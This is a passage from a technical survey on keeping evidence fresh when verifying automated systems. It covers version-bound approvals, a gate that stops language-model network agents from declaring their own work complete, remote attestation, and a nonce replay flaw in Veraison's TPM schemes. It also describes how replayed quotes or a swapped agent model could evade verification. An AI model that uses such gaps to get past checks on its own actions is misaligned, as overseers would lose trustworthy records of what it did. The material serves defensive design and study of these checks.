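One company already uses a rule of this kind. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how five automated processes plan, write, review and release code for MewDesign, a commercial design product. The processes coordinate through shared records on GitHub. An approval or test result for one version of the code cannot support a claim about another, even if both versions belong to the same proposed change.

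Pang and colleagues report an episode in which a new version arrived after the earlier one had been approved and tested. The workflow then treated the approval and test results as invalid. Five proposed changes reached the lock that ties a test release to an exact version. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. This is a company's account of its own system, with no comparison group, so it shows that the rule is workable but not how many errors it prevents. A new version can also still arrive after the workflow reads the current version and before it acts on it.

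Matching evidence to versions more strictly means repeating more work. If evidence is valid for only one version of the whole project, correcting a spelling mistake in the manual invalidates every test result. But if it is tied only to the code a test names, it will still count as valid after relevant changes elsewhere. For example, if a module called *app* uses another called *core*, an edit to *core* can break *app* without changing any of the code in *app*.

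In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) tie each claim to a hash of the module it concerns and of every module that module depends on, directly or indirectly. If *app* depends on *core*, an edit to *core* makes a claim about *app* stale but doesn't affect claims about modules that don't depend on *core*. They prove that a claim becomes stale if and only if one of the hashed modules has changed. The method doesn't use a clock, and a claim can remain valid for years.

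Tiwari and colleagues tested their own tool on five public code repositories, using scripts and no language models. They compared three choices of what to hash. Hashing the whole repository required a new check of every claim. Hashes that followed the dependencies required new checks for 7.9% to 81.9% of claims, depending on the repository. This wide range suggests that the saving depends on how closely a project's parts are connected. Hashes of single modules missed 23% to 68% of the necessary checks.

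Their proof is reliable only if the list of dependencies is complete. Assay counts a dependency when one file imports another, which a program can find by reading the code. The list leaves out databases and outside services, so a change in one of them can break a test while the hash stays the same.

### Proving that a network repair worked

Computer networks have many hidden dependencies. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies language-model agents that configure and repair these networks. In its prototype, EvidenceNet, each agent controls one router. An agent can confirm that its own router accepted a command, but not that a distant router responded as intended. The system still has to decide when the whole job is complete, and that decision may lead it to move traffic or remove a backup route.

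EvidenceNet takes the decision away from the agents. A completion contract, which they cannot change, lists the observations needed and specifies the router, exact query, success condition and freshness rule for each. If two routers should recognise each other as neighbours, the contract requires an observation from each. After the agents have made their changes, ordinary software runs the queries and stores the complete output with its source and time. A program called the gate then checks these records against the contract.

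Having software collect the evidence also avoids relying on an agent to remember to do it. In one case from *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents whose surroundings change during a task, the agent's source of task evidence went out of date partway through. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, reconnected to the current source, finished the code and ran the available tests, but never fetched the evidence again. Its work failed the freshness check, though its code passed the task check. The task had not changed, so the omission did no damage, but the agent could not have known that without checking.

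EvidenceNet detects change with a counter, the global epoch, that increases by one after every successful configuration command that passes through the system. Each observation is tagged with the counter's value at the time. Suppose the software queries routers A and B while the counter is at 12, and an agent then changes a setting on router C. The counter moves to 13, and the gate rejects both observations until the software queries A and B again. The gate repeats its checks just before the system declares the job complete, in case another command has arrived since the previous check.

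This applies the rule that evidence must postdate the last change, but uses a counter instead of a clock. An observation made one second before a command is too old, while one made an hour ago is acceptable if no command has followed it. The world-state epochs in ReplayBench work similarly but keep a separate counter for each object.

### Old observations of a broken network

To test the gate, Zhang and colleagues took the recorded commands from one successful run of each of three networking tasks. They replayed each set three times on a live test network under each of five conditions, which gave nine cases per condition. They compared EvidenceNet with a check based only on the content of the observations. The table shows how many cases each accepted.

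| Evidence | Network works? | Content check | EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and correct | yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| One record swapped for another | yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| From before a fault | no | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| From after the fault | no | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The network was broken in both of the last two rows. The content check detected the fault every time it received current observations and missed it every time it received old ones, so the misses came from stale information rather than inadequate criteria. The nine cases come from only three recorded runs, and the gate applies a fixed rule, so the repetitions add little evidence. The test shows that the rule works as designed when the counter registers the change.

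In another test, the researchers replayed 45 sets of commands, of which 32 produced a working network and 13 did not. A method that judged only from the commands and their immediate results accepted none of them, because a router's acceptance of a command doesn't establish what the network does next. EvidenceNet, which queried the routers afterwards, accepted the 32 working sets and rejected the other 13. Like PCM's test records, the command records accurately described a past event but didn't establish the present state.

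EvidenceNet also uses a language model to review the evidence. The review made no difference in the nine stale cases, which the fixed rules rejected on their own. To test whether the review could catch what the rules missed, the researchers put visible defects into 24 collections of evidence that otherwise satisfied the gate. Some contained an outdated snapshot, and others an observation that a later one contradicted. Two models reviewed every collection three times and accepted all 24. A simple program written for these defects rejected all 24, though it would not recognise new ones. ReplayBench's age labels had a similarly weak effect on GPT-5.5.

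The outdated snapshots also point to a weakness in the counter, which records when the software made a query, not how old the information in the answer is. If a router replies from a stored copy, the gate will treat the reply as current.

### Changes the counter does not register

The counter goes up only when a command passes through EvidenceNet. If an engineer logs in to a router directly, or a cable breaks, the counter does not change and earlier observations remain acceptable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype cannot detect changes that bypass it. They also assume that the routers report their own state accurately.

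Even a registered change can take effect after the evidence is collected, because route changes take time to spread from router to router. Suppose a command at 10:00:00 raises the counter to 13, the software queries a distant router at 10:00:02, and the new route reaches that router at 10:00:06. The observation is later than the last command but describes the network before the command had taken full effect. EvidenceNet waits for a fixed period before it collects observations, but the researchers note that this doesn't prove the network has settled. The software also queries the routers one after another, so the results may combine router states that never existed at the same time.

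The single counter can also be too strict, because any command makes every observation stale, including those it could not have affected. In the repair tests, for example, the researchers introduced faults on one router at a time, and one round of repairs by the agents fixed all nine cases. But in every case the agents sent commands to all three routers. Each command raised the counter, so the software had to repeat all the observations.

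The researchers propose giving each observation its own list of the resources that can affect it, much as Assay does for code. A change to one router's filter would then invalidate only the observations that depend on it. They have not tested this, and dependencies are harder to find in a network than in a code repository. Assay finds them by reading files, whereas the effects of a routing change spread through messages between machines. Where the dependencies are uncertain, the researchers recommend keeping the single counter and repeating the queries.

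Neither kind of counter helps with the broken cable. The system has to either query the routers again at regular intervals or put an age limit on each observation and accept that the latest one may be wrong until it expires.

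## Attestation reports: a nonce gap in Veraison and an age limit at a road junction

EvidenceNet relies on routers to report their own state accurately. But if an intruder has replaced a router's software, the replacement writes the report. Remote attestation addresses this by having a protected part of a machine, often a separate security chip, sign a record of the software running on the machine. Another computer then compares the record with expected values.

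*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides this work among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict, for example by deciding whether to send patient records to the machine.

The verifier and the relying party check ages one after the other, so their limits add up. In the timestamp example in an appendix to the IETF document, the verifier checks the age of the evidence, and the relying party later checks the age of the verdict. If each allows 300 seconds, the relying party can act on evidence that is almost 600 seconds old. The relying party also has to repeat its check each time it uses the verdict. If it checks only when a machine connects and then serves that machine all day, the verdict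 will be hours old by the last request.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish when an attester produced its evidence.

| Method | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Synchronised clocks that the parties trust | Some attesters have no trustworthy clock |
| Nonce | An extra exchange of messages | The verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent |
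| Epoch identifier | A distributor that regularly sends a new value to all parties | An attacker can delay the values |

The first two are familiar from Kerberos, but clocks are a particular problem in attestation because many processors have a protected area for sensitive programs, and often the only clock is outside it, where an intruder could change the time.

With the third method, the attester includes the latest epoch identifier in its evidence, and the verifier checks that the identifier is current. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier's memory doesn't grow with the number of attesters. These identifiers change at intervals, whereas the epoch counters in ReplayBench and EvidenceNet change when something happens to the system. *Epoch Markers* (2026), an IETF draft from July, defines data formats for epoch identifiers.

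Identifiers reach some machines later than others, so the verifier also has to accept a few earlier ones. Suppose the distributor sends a new identifier every 10 seconds, and the last machine can receive it 20 seconds after the first. The verifier needs to accept the current identifier and the two before it, so each remains usable for 30 seconds after the verifier receives it. Many pieces of evidence can contain the same identifier, so this method, like an age limit, still needs a spent-token ledger to prevent the same evidence from being used twice.

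If an attacker drops the identifiers on their way to one machine, that machine stays in an old epoch and other machines will reject its evidence. Delaying the identifiers can be worse, because a verifier that hasn't yet received the new one will accept evidence from the previous epoch as fresh, even if an intruder has taken over the attester in the meantime. According to Birkholz and colleagues, a transport that detects missing or reordered messages helps against those two attacks, but not against delay.

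None of the three methods shows that the evidence is still true when the relying party acts. The IETF document says that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that the goal is only evidence recent enough for the recipient to accept. If a reply takes two seconds to arrive and an intruder changes the software after one second, the verifier will approve a compromised machine.

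A nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may still be old, as when a cached answer gets a new time stamp. RFC 9334 makes the signer responsible for ensuring that stored values are still fresh when it signs them.

### Records of an agent's actions

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that follows this architecture. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Anton Sokolov used it to check a record of one tool call by an automated agent. An agent's own software normally writes such records, so someone who swaps the agent's model for a cheaper one or disables a safety filter can still produce a complete and correctly signed record.

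Sokolov therefore bound the record to a TPM, a security chip that holds keys and keeps measurements in special registers. Software cannot simply write a value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means that the chip hashes the old value together with the new input *m*:

new value = H(old value ‖ *m*).

Sokolov extended one register with a hash of the outcome in the agent's record, and three others with hashes standing for the firmware, the boot program and the core of the operating system. The chip then signed a digest of all four registers together with the verifier's nonce, producing a signed statement called a quote. Sokolov had already given Veraison the chip's public key and the digest to expect.

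Veraison approved the original quote. When Sokolov put a different outcome into the register, Veraison rejected the quote because the digest no longer matched. It also rejected a quote after he changed a single byte, because the signature check failed. These tests covered one example of substitution and one of forgery.

The TPM chip was emulated in software, so the tests don't measure the protection that real hardware gives. The three software measurements were hashes of labels such as "firmware-v1", not of actual programs. Veraison could detect the changed outcome only because it already had a digest that covered the original. The test therefore shows that nobody can replace the outcome unnoticed once the verifier has its digest, but it doesn't show that the outcome was true when the agent recorded it.

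### A nonce that the verifier never compared

Sokolov had expected Veraison to reject a replayed quote, as the simple checker in his earlier work had. Veraison creates a new nonce for each session and sends it to the attester, which includes it in the signed part of the quote. But tpm-enacttrust, the Veraison scheme that handled these quotes, checked only the signature and the register digest, and never compared the nonce in the quote with the one for the session.

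A replay-only adversary who copied one good quote could therefore submit it in a later session and get a new, signed approval for the same machine, whatever software the machine was running by then. The attack would work until someone changed the machine's key or expected digest.

The omission was hard to notice because Veraison's verdict contained a nonce. Veraison copied that nonce from its own session, not from the quote, so it was always current. A draft standard for certificate requests, IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), describes a design in which the verdict includes the nonce from the evidence and the relying party compares it with the expected nonce. A relying party that tried this with Veraison's verdicts would have found a match every time, even for a replayed quote.

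Sokolov also read the code of four other schemes in Veraison. He found the same gap in parsec-tpm, although he did not run that scheme. The other three, psa-iot, arm-cca and sevsnp, compare the nonces and reject a mismatch. Veraison's general framework leaves this comparison to each scheme, and both schemes for TPM quotes lacked it. The fault is in the verifier's code, so it doesn't depend on whether the TPM is real.

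His correction adds one line that makes the nonce from the quote available to Veraison's policy rules, and a short rule that compares it with the session's nonce. The rule also has to convert between two text encodings of the nonce, which differ in two of their 64 characters. About three in four random 32-byte nonces contain at least one of those characters, so a direct comparison would have rejected most genuine quotes.

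To test the correction, Sokolov submitted a quote in its own session, and Veraison approved it. He then sent the identical bytes to a new session, and Veraison rejected them. Both published results come from the corrected verifier. He reports that the uncorrected verifier approves the copy, as its code implies, but he published no result file showing this.

The new rule changes only the overall status in the verdict. The detailed rating of the machine's software stays positive even for a replayed quote, so a relying party that reads only this rating would still accept the replay.

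Sokolov reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. Sokolov says the change doesn't include his comparison rule. If so, an operator would still need to add a rule before the verifier could reject a replayed quote. He describes the fault as a missing check in a reference scheme, not in a production service.

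### A green light for an ambulance

With a working nonce check, a relying party can request a new report for each decision. Many systems instead produce reports at regular intervals and use the latest one, which saves time but means that the report was made some time before the request arrives.

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied this arrangement at a road junction. An approaching emergency vehicle asks for a green light, and a roadside computer has to decide before the vehicle arrives. The computer may grant the request only if a recent report shows that the computer's own software is intact, because a compromised computer could give anybody a green light.

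The vehicle identifies itself by a hardware address and a hash of its software, both of which are easy to copy. The study explicitly leaves replay of these credentials out of its threat model and assumes that the reports are authentic. Its results concern the drawbacks of an age limit and don't show how well the limit stops an attacker.

The vehicle and the junction were simulated, but the vehicle's small controller and the roadside computer, which had a TPM, were real. The verifier, the software that checked the reports, also ran on the roadside computer. The researchers point out that an intruder who had taken over that computer could ignore a bad verdict. They suggest moving the verifier to a separate machine or having the traffic signal obtain the verdict independently.

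The time available for a decision depends on the vehicle. If it is *d* metres away and travelling at *v* metres per second, the deadline is

*D* = *d*/*v*

seconds after the request. This is an upper limit, because a real signal also needs time to clear other traffic from the junction. Let *L* be the time the decision takes, and *a* the age of the latest report when the request arrives. The report's age at the time of the decision is then *a* + *L*. With an age limit of Δ, the system grants the request only if the report shows no tampering and

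*a* + *L* ≤ Δ and *L* ≤ *D*.

If the report shows tampering, the system records an integrity failure. Otherwise it checks the report's age and records the refusal as stale if the report is too old. It records a refusal as late only if the report passes both of these checks and the deadline has passed. ("Stale" is the study's word for a report that has expired.)

### Why a late decision counts as stale

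Suppose the age limit is no longer than the deadline, so Δ ≤ *D*, and a decision is late, so *L* > *D*. A periodic report exists before the request arrives, which means that *a* is at least 0. Therefore

*a* + *L* ≥ *L* > *D* ≥ Δ.

The report is also too old. The system checks age first, so it records this refusal and every other late decision as stale. Nikou and colleagues conclude that lateness cannot be observed under these conditions.

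For example, a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h covers 25 metres per second, so if it is 50 metres away, the deadline is 2 seconds. If heavy network traffic delays the decision to 2.3 seconds, it is 0.3 seconds late. The table shows what the system records in four cases.

| Age limit Δ | When the report was made | Its age at the decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.4 s before the request | 2.7 s | stale |
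| 3 s | 0.4 s before the request | 2.7 s | late |
| 3 s | 1.0 s before the request | 3.3 s | stale |
| 2 s | 1.9 s after the request | 0.4 s | late |

A limit longer than the deadline makes it possible to record lateness but doesn't guarantee it, as the third row shows. In the last row, the system asked for a new report after receiving the request, so *a* is negative and the derivation no longer applies. The refusal appears as late even with the shorter limit.

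The recorded reason affects how an operator tries to fix the problem. An operator who sees a series of stale refusals will probably make the reports more frequent, which doesn't shorten a decision that takes 2.3 seconds. An attacker who floods the network to delay decisions would also cause refusals that the log attributes to stale reports.

With a fixed age limit, the same system can record different reasons for the same delay. If Δ is 5 seconds and a vehicle is 100 metres away, the deadline is 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.3 seconds at 110 km/h. Because the age limit passes before the slower vehicle's deadline, the system could record a late decision as late only for the faster vehicle.

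But the information is lost only because the system records a single reason. It has the times of the request and the decision, as well as the deadline, so it could record both comparisons. The operator would then see that a refusal was both stale and late. This is much easier than changing the age limit, which also affects how many requests the system grants.

### How often the junction refuses

The researchers set the age limit equal to the deadline for each request, so Δ = *D*. They reasoned that a decision should not depend on a report older than the time left to make it. With this limit, a request succeeds only if

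*a* + *L* ≤ *D*.

They measured *L* in 50 trials without extra network traffic. The average was 0.42 seconds, 95% of decisions took no more than about 0.56 seconds, and the slowest took 0.62. Querying the attestation software took an average of 0.03 seconds of that time.

They then calculated the outcome for 60 combinations of four distances (20 to 150 metres), three speeds (50 to 110 km/h) and five report ages (zero to the full interval between reports). They counted a combination as workable if at least 95% of the measured decision times met both limits.

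| Interval between reports | Combinations refused |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| 1 s | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| 2 s | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| 5 s | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| 10 s | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The roadside computer's normal interval was 2 seconds, and its software tolerated gaps of up to 10 seconds. At the normal interval, the vehicle is only 20 metres away in 11 of the 14 refused combinations and 50 metres away in the other three. The percentages therefore depend on the distances the researchers chose and are not refusal rates for real traffic. An actual junction could avoid most of these refusals by detecting vehicles earlier.

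The same condition determines how much earlier the vehicle has to make its request. At 110 km/h, a vehicle covers 30.6 metres per second. If the latest report is 2 seconds old and the decision takes 0.56 seconds, the system needs 2.56 seconds, so the vehicle has to make its request at least 78 metres away. This minimum distance falls to 17 metres with a brand-new report and rises to 323 metres with one that is 10 seconds old.

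At shorter distances, the outcome depends on when the request arrives. A vehicle 50 metres away at 110 km/h has a deadline of 1.64 seconds, so the system can use only reports up to about 1.08 seconds old. If reports come every 2 seconds, nearly half of such requests will fail, even though the vehicle, the roadside computer and the network are all working properly.

Setting Δ = *D* caused all these refusals. No measured decision missed its deadline, because the slowest took 0.62 seconds and the shortest deadline in the calculation was 0.65 seconds. With a fixed age limit of 3 seconds and the normal 2-second interval, every report would have been recent enough and the system would have granted all 60 combinations.

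Such a limit is not obviously less safe. Under the researchers' rule, a vehicle 150 metres away at 50 km/h can rely on a 10-second-old report, while a fast vehicle close to the junction needs one less than a second old. But the vehicle's speed does not affect how quickly an intruder could change the roadside computer. The deadline limits how long a decision can take, whereas the age limit should depend on how quickly the reported fact can change. Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a policy choice and that a fixed limit would be equally admissible.

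They also tested a busy network, adding about 17,000 messages per second. The average decision time rose by 27%, to 0.54 seconds, and the slowest decision took 0.66 seconds, just over the shortest deadline. There were only seven of these trials, enough to show that traffic slows decisions but not to estimate by how much. In a separate calculation, multiplying all the original decision times by five removed 19 of the 46 workable combinations. Lengthening the interval from 2 to 10 seconds removed 22. An operator can change the interval in a settings file, whereas faster decisions may require new equipment.

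### When no new report arrives

If reports stop, the latest one eventually exceeds the age limit. The roadside computer then refuses every request, and the ambulance gets no priority. A simpler system that read only the last verdict would keep granting requests until the software detected the gap, which could take 10 seconds.

The study describes a refusal as safe for the junction, but it is also a denial of service to the ambulance. The researchers didn't estimate the consequences of that denial, and they measured no collisions, journey times or delays to emergency vehicles. Two refusals took place on the real equipment, one after an unregistered controller made a request and one after the researchers changed a protected file on the roadside computer. The researchers only calculated the refusals for staleness, and they carried out no attack.

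For some machines, doing nothing when fresh evidence stops arriving is the more dangerous response. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of malware that prevents a machine from restarting so that nobody can install an update that would remove it. A protected timer can solve this by forcing a restart into a known good state if regular, fresh verdicts on the machine's health stop arriving. However, an attacker who can block the verdicts can then make a healthy machine restart repeatedly.

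### Periodic reports or reports on request

Making a report for each request avoids the wait for the next interval, but the time needed to produce it comes out of the deadline. Suppose it takes *R* seconds in addition to the normal decision time *L*. The request then succeeds if

*R* + *L* ≤ *D*.

This has the same form as the condition for periodic reports with Δ = *D*, except that *R* replaces *a*. A new report is therefore better whenever the system can produce it in less time than the stored report's age. With a 2-second interval, the stored report is 1 second old on average, so a report on request would usually be better if it took, say, 0.3 seconds. The study doesn't include the time its TPM needs to produce a report, and it leaves such a policy to future work.

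Even this would probably fail in the study's tightest case, 20 metres at 110 km/h. The deadline there is 0.65 seconds and the decision can take 0.56, which can leave only 0.09 seconds for the report.

The comparison changes if the age limit is longer than the deadline. With a limit of 3 seconds and reports at the normal interval, the system can use any stored report and avoid the delay of requesting a new one. A new report would still be better evidence, because an intruder would have less time to act between the report and the decision.

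A nonce ties a report on request to a single exchange, so a copy is useless in any other exchange if the verifier checks the nonce. A periodic report remains usable until it exceeds the age limit, and the junction system has no nonce to tie a report to a vehicle's request. However, stored reports can keep a system running through a short outage, as signed metadata files do in The Update Framework. A system that needs a new report for every decision stops as soon as it cannot reach the verifier.

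Producing reports on request can also create a new way to attack a device, because anyone who can send requests can keep its security chip busy. RFC 9334 notes that some flexibility about freshness lets machines store and reuse reports, which is especially valuable when producing one uses much of a device's resources. A roadside computer could limit the load by letting several vehicles share a report less than a second old.

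A combined rule would use the stored report if it is within the age limit and otherwise request a new one if there is time. For a vehicle 50 metres away at 110 km/h, the deadline is 1.64 seconds, and in this example the age limit is the same. A stored report that is already 1.5 seconds old would be 2.06 seconds old at the time of the decision, which is too old. If a new report takes 0.3 seconds, the system can decide after 0.86 seconds and give the ambulance its green light. If the vehicle is only 20 metres away, there is no time for a new report, and the system has to refuse.

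## Estimating how fast evidence goes out of date

For the road junction, Nikou and colleagues based their age limit on the vehicle's deadline rather than on how fast the reported fact could change. With any fixed window, the checker also fully accepts evidence one second before the limit and ignores it one second after. A checker with a rough estimate of how fast a fact changes can lower its trust in the evidence gradually, and can use the same estimate to set a cut-off.

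### A fact that can fail and return

Suppose a warehouse signs a report of a count at 10:00, which found a spare part in stock. The part can sell out and later come back. Let *a* be the rate at which the fact fails while it holds, *b* the rate at which it returns after failing, and *h*(*t*) the chance that it holds *t* hours after the count. In a very short time d*t*, a part in stock sells out with probability *a* d*t*, and a missing part comes back with probability *b* d*t*. The chance therefore changes at the rate

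d*h*/d*t* = −*a h* + *b*(1 − *h*) = *b* − (*a* + *b*)*h*.

The change stops when *h* reaches *p*∗ = *b*/(*a* + *b*), the share of the time that the part is in stock in the long run. Any distance from *p*∗ shrinks exponentially at the rate *a* + *b*. The count found the part in stock, so *h*(0) = 1 and

*h*(*t*) = *p*∗ + (1 − *p*∗) exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*).

In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, the economists Kolb and Zhou (2026) use this formula to calculate what a listener should believe about a changing fact. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to records in an agent's memory.

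As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.1 per hour and *b* is 0.05 per hour, so the part stays in stock for 10 hours on average and out of stock for 20. Then *p*∗ is 1/3, and a part seen in stock has a 0.91 chance of being in stock one hour later, 0.65 after five hours and 0.37 after twenty. Skeptical dilution has the same exponential form, but here the limit and the rate both come from the fact instead of the contract.

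The formula also shows that a duplicate report adds no information, since the buyer already knew the part was in stock at 10:00. The chance that the part is in stock at 15:00 is 0.65 whether the report has arrived once or ten times. If a count at noon found no parts, the 10:00 report no longer affects the estimate. Both points hold only if counts are never wrong. If counts can be wrong, two independent counts are stronger evidence than one, so the checker again needs a way to recognise copies. It also needs the authenticated time of the count itself, not just of the signature.

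### From the curve to a window

To find the longest window that keeps the chance at or above some level *c*, set *h*(Δ) equal to *c* and solve for Δ:

Δ = ln((1 − *p*∗)/(*c* − *p*∗)) / (*a* + *b*).

With the invented rates and *c* = 0.8, the window is ln(0.667/0.467)/0.15, or about 2.4 hours. It is 31 minutes for *c* = 0.95 and 6.1 hours for *c* = 0.6. If *c* is 1/3 or less, the formula gives no limit, because the part is in stock a third of the time anyway.

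The minimum acceptable chance that a report is still true depends on what the system does with it. If acting on a false report does four times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the report is true is above 4/5. The same stock report can therefore be recent enough for answering a customer's question but too old for promising a delivery.

The next table shows what happens if a designer sets a 2.4-hour window based on the invented rates, but the true rates are different.

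| True *a* per hour | True *b* per hour | Correct window for 0.8 | Chance that the fact holds after 2.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.1 hours | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 hours | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.4 hours | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 hours | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.2 hours | 0.64 |

An error in the failure rate *a* matters far more than one in the return rate *b*, because few facts have time to fail and return within a short window. When *c* is high, the window is roughly (1 − *c*)/*a*, which is 2 hours here. The return rate matters more when *c* is lower. For *c* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, the window is 6.9 hours if a failed fact never returns, 9.2 hours if *b* is 0.05, and unlimited if *b* is 0.1.

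Estimating *a* takes a lot of data. Suppose the warehouse's log covers 120 hours in which the part was in stock, and the part sold out 12 times. The estimate is 0.1 an hour, but with so few events a 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.17, which corresponds to freshness windows from 4.9 hours down to 1.3. If the log comes from one count a day, the estimate will also tend to be too low, since the part can sell out and be restocked between counts.

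The model assumes that the fact is equally likely to stop being true at any moment. This assumption doesn't hold for facts with a known end time, such as a contractor's permission that ends at 17:00 on Friday. For such facts, the issuer should write the expiry time into the evidence.

### A confident plan on twelve-minute-old evidence

A system can overlook the age of its evidence even when nobody is attacking it. *TRW* (Chang, 2026) presents TRACE-RealWorld, a set of checks for agents that plan from a predicted picture of the physical world, and tests it in simulated flood rescues over real geography. In one disputed case, the system had authorised a plan at a confidence of 0.974 on evidence that was 718 seconds (about twelve minutes) old. Chang leaves the causal question open, so the case doesn't prove that the old evidence did any harm, but it does show that a very high confidence score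 can be based on old evidence.

How much the twelve minutes matter depends on how quickly the route closes and reopens. If a route had a 0.974 chance of being open when it was observed, that chance would fall only to 0.96 after 718 seconds at the rates in the stock example, but to 0.81 at ten times those rates. Chang found that the system's route probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often routes were open, but he limits this result to an average over predictions one step ahead.

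A river level doesn't switch between two values, so Chang analyses it as a random walk, a quantity that moves up and down unpredictably and whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. Suppose boats can't use a channel once the water passes a certain mark. If the last reading was *d* below the mark and is *u* minutes old, the chance that the water is now above the mark is

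Φ(−*d*/(σ√*u*)),

where σ is the typical movement in one minute and Φ(*x*) the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With invented values of 5 cm for *d* and 2 cm for σ, the chance after 718 seconds is 23%. Keeping it below 5% requires a reading less than 2.3 minutes old. But if the last reading was 10 cm below the mark, the same 5% allows 9.2 minutes. The window therefore depends on what the evidence says as well as on how fast the river moves, and one age limit for all readings will be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

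Chang also proves that more frequent readings can't remove the risk. In this example, if a reading takes a minute to reach the system, the water has passed the mark before the reading arrives in 0.6% of cases. For a trip that needs an open channel throughout, the chance that the channel is closed at some point is twice the chance that it is closed at the end. These results assume that the water level has no trend, but floodwater often rises steadily, which would make the true windows shorter.

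TRACE-RealWorld makes a new observation when the result could change the decision and is worth the effort of getting it. In the simulations, this adaptive rule led to fewer actions on stale information than the best fixed interval, but it served fewer cases and completed fewer rescues. Chang doesn't claim the adaptive rule is better overall. His analysis suggests that a fixed interval can do as well when most observations go out of date at similar speeds.

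### Choosing what to check again

An agent with many old records can't check them all. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a language-model agent starts with 26 true facts about a simulated world, such as which paths are open and what fuse a device needs. The facts then change and change back unannounced while the agent carries out delivery orders for 2,000 steps. When it made no checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a record that was still true and on 6.3% of those that relied on one that had become false.

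The scheduling method, ERRAND, gives each record a probability *q* of being stale (1 − *h* in the notation above). This probability drifts towards its long-run value until the agent sees the fact again. If a record depends on several facts, ERRAND treats them as independent, so a record that depends on two facts, each holding with probability 0.9, holds with probability 0.81.

A check uses steps that the agent could have spent on its orders. Let ℓ be the loss from using a stale record, and *g* the benefit the agent gives up by not using a record that is still true. If the agent is using the record, a check prevents an expected loss of *q*ℓ. If it has set the record aside, a check recovers an expected benefit of (1 − *q*)*g*. ERRAND takes the smaller of the two as the value of checking:

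min(*q*ℓ, (1 − *q*)*g*).

With ℓ = 30 and *g* = 10, this value is 0.6 when *q* is 0.02, peaks at 7.5 when *q* is 0.25, and falls to 0.5 when *q* is 0.95. There is no need to check a record that is almost certainly true, or one that is so likely to be false that it should no longer be used. The oldest record is therefore not always the one to check.

ERRAND then multiplies the value by how often the agent uses the record and by how long the answer will stay useful, and applies a discount for location. The useful time comes from the same formula as Δ above, capped at the number of steps left. Facts that change often can get a longer useful time than facts that change less. In the experiment, facts in the first group failed at a nominal rate of 0.006 a step and returned at 0.020, while facts in the second failed at 0.002 and returned at 0.0025. By that formula, a fact in the second group drops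 below a 0.7 chance of holding after 250 steps without an observation. A fact in the first group fails three times as often but never drops below 0.7, because it soon returns.

Finally, ERRAND divides by the number of steps the check would take and compares the result with a threshold, which is higher when the budget is tight. If no record clears the threshold, the agent carries on with its orders. The agent also compares whatever it passes with its records, without taking extra steps, and keeps replaced values in case they become true again.

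Wu and colleagues compared their method with simpler policies under three budgets. The table shows the percentage of relevant steps that succeeded.

| Policy | 6 steps per 100 for checks | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Hide every stale record, with perfect knowledge | 53.8 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Check records at random | 55.1 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Check records on a fixed schedule | 58.1 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
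| Check the most doubtful record whenever possible | 57.8 | 61.9 | 66.2 |
| ERRAND | 65.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 |

The second row is the most relevant to freshness windows. Its policy used the simulation's log to hide exactly the records that were false at that moment, which no real age limit could do, yet it gained less than three points over doing nothing. When the agent used a record, it succeeded 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with ERRAND and the middle budget, but in the other cases it had no information. Rejecting stale evidence, even perfectly, is much less useful than replacing it.

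ERRAND's lead is large, but it missed the target Wu and colleagues had set in advance, which was to beat the most-doubtful-first policy on every measure under at least two of the three budgets. It did so under one. With a smaller language model, its lead under the middle budget shrank from 10.0 points to 2.1. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, in a scripted world where facts switch back and forth much as the method assumes.

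One device in the experiment shows how much luck can matter. Its required fuse changed at step 641. Under the most-doubtful-first policy, the agent had checked the requirement at step 503, relied on that answer at step 720 and failed. Under ERRAND, the agent had no fuse check scheduled, but it passed the device at step 690 on its way to check something else, saw the new requirement and succeeded at step 722.

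A separate test in a simulated world of software tools varied how fast the facts really changed. The columns give the total rate of change, *a* + *b*.

| Policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERRAND | 69.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| ERRAND with the true rate supplied | 71.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Most doubtful record first | 66.0% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Schedule based on published half-lives | 68.3% | 58.2% | 46.7% |

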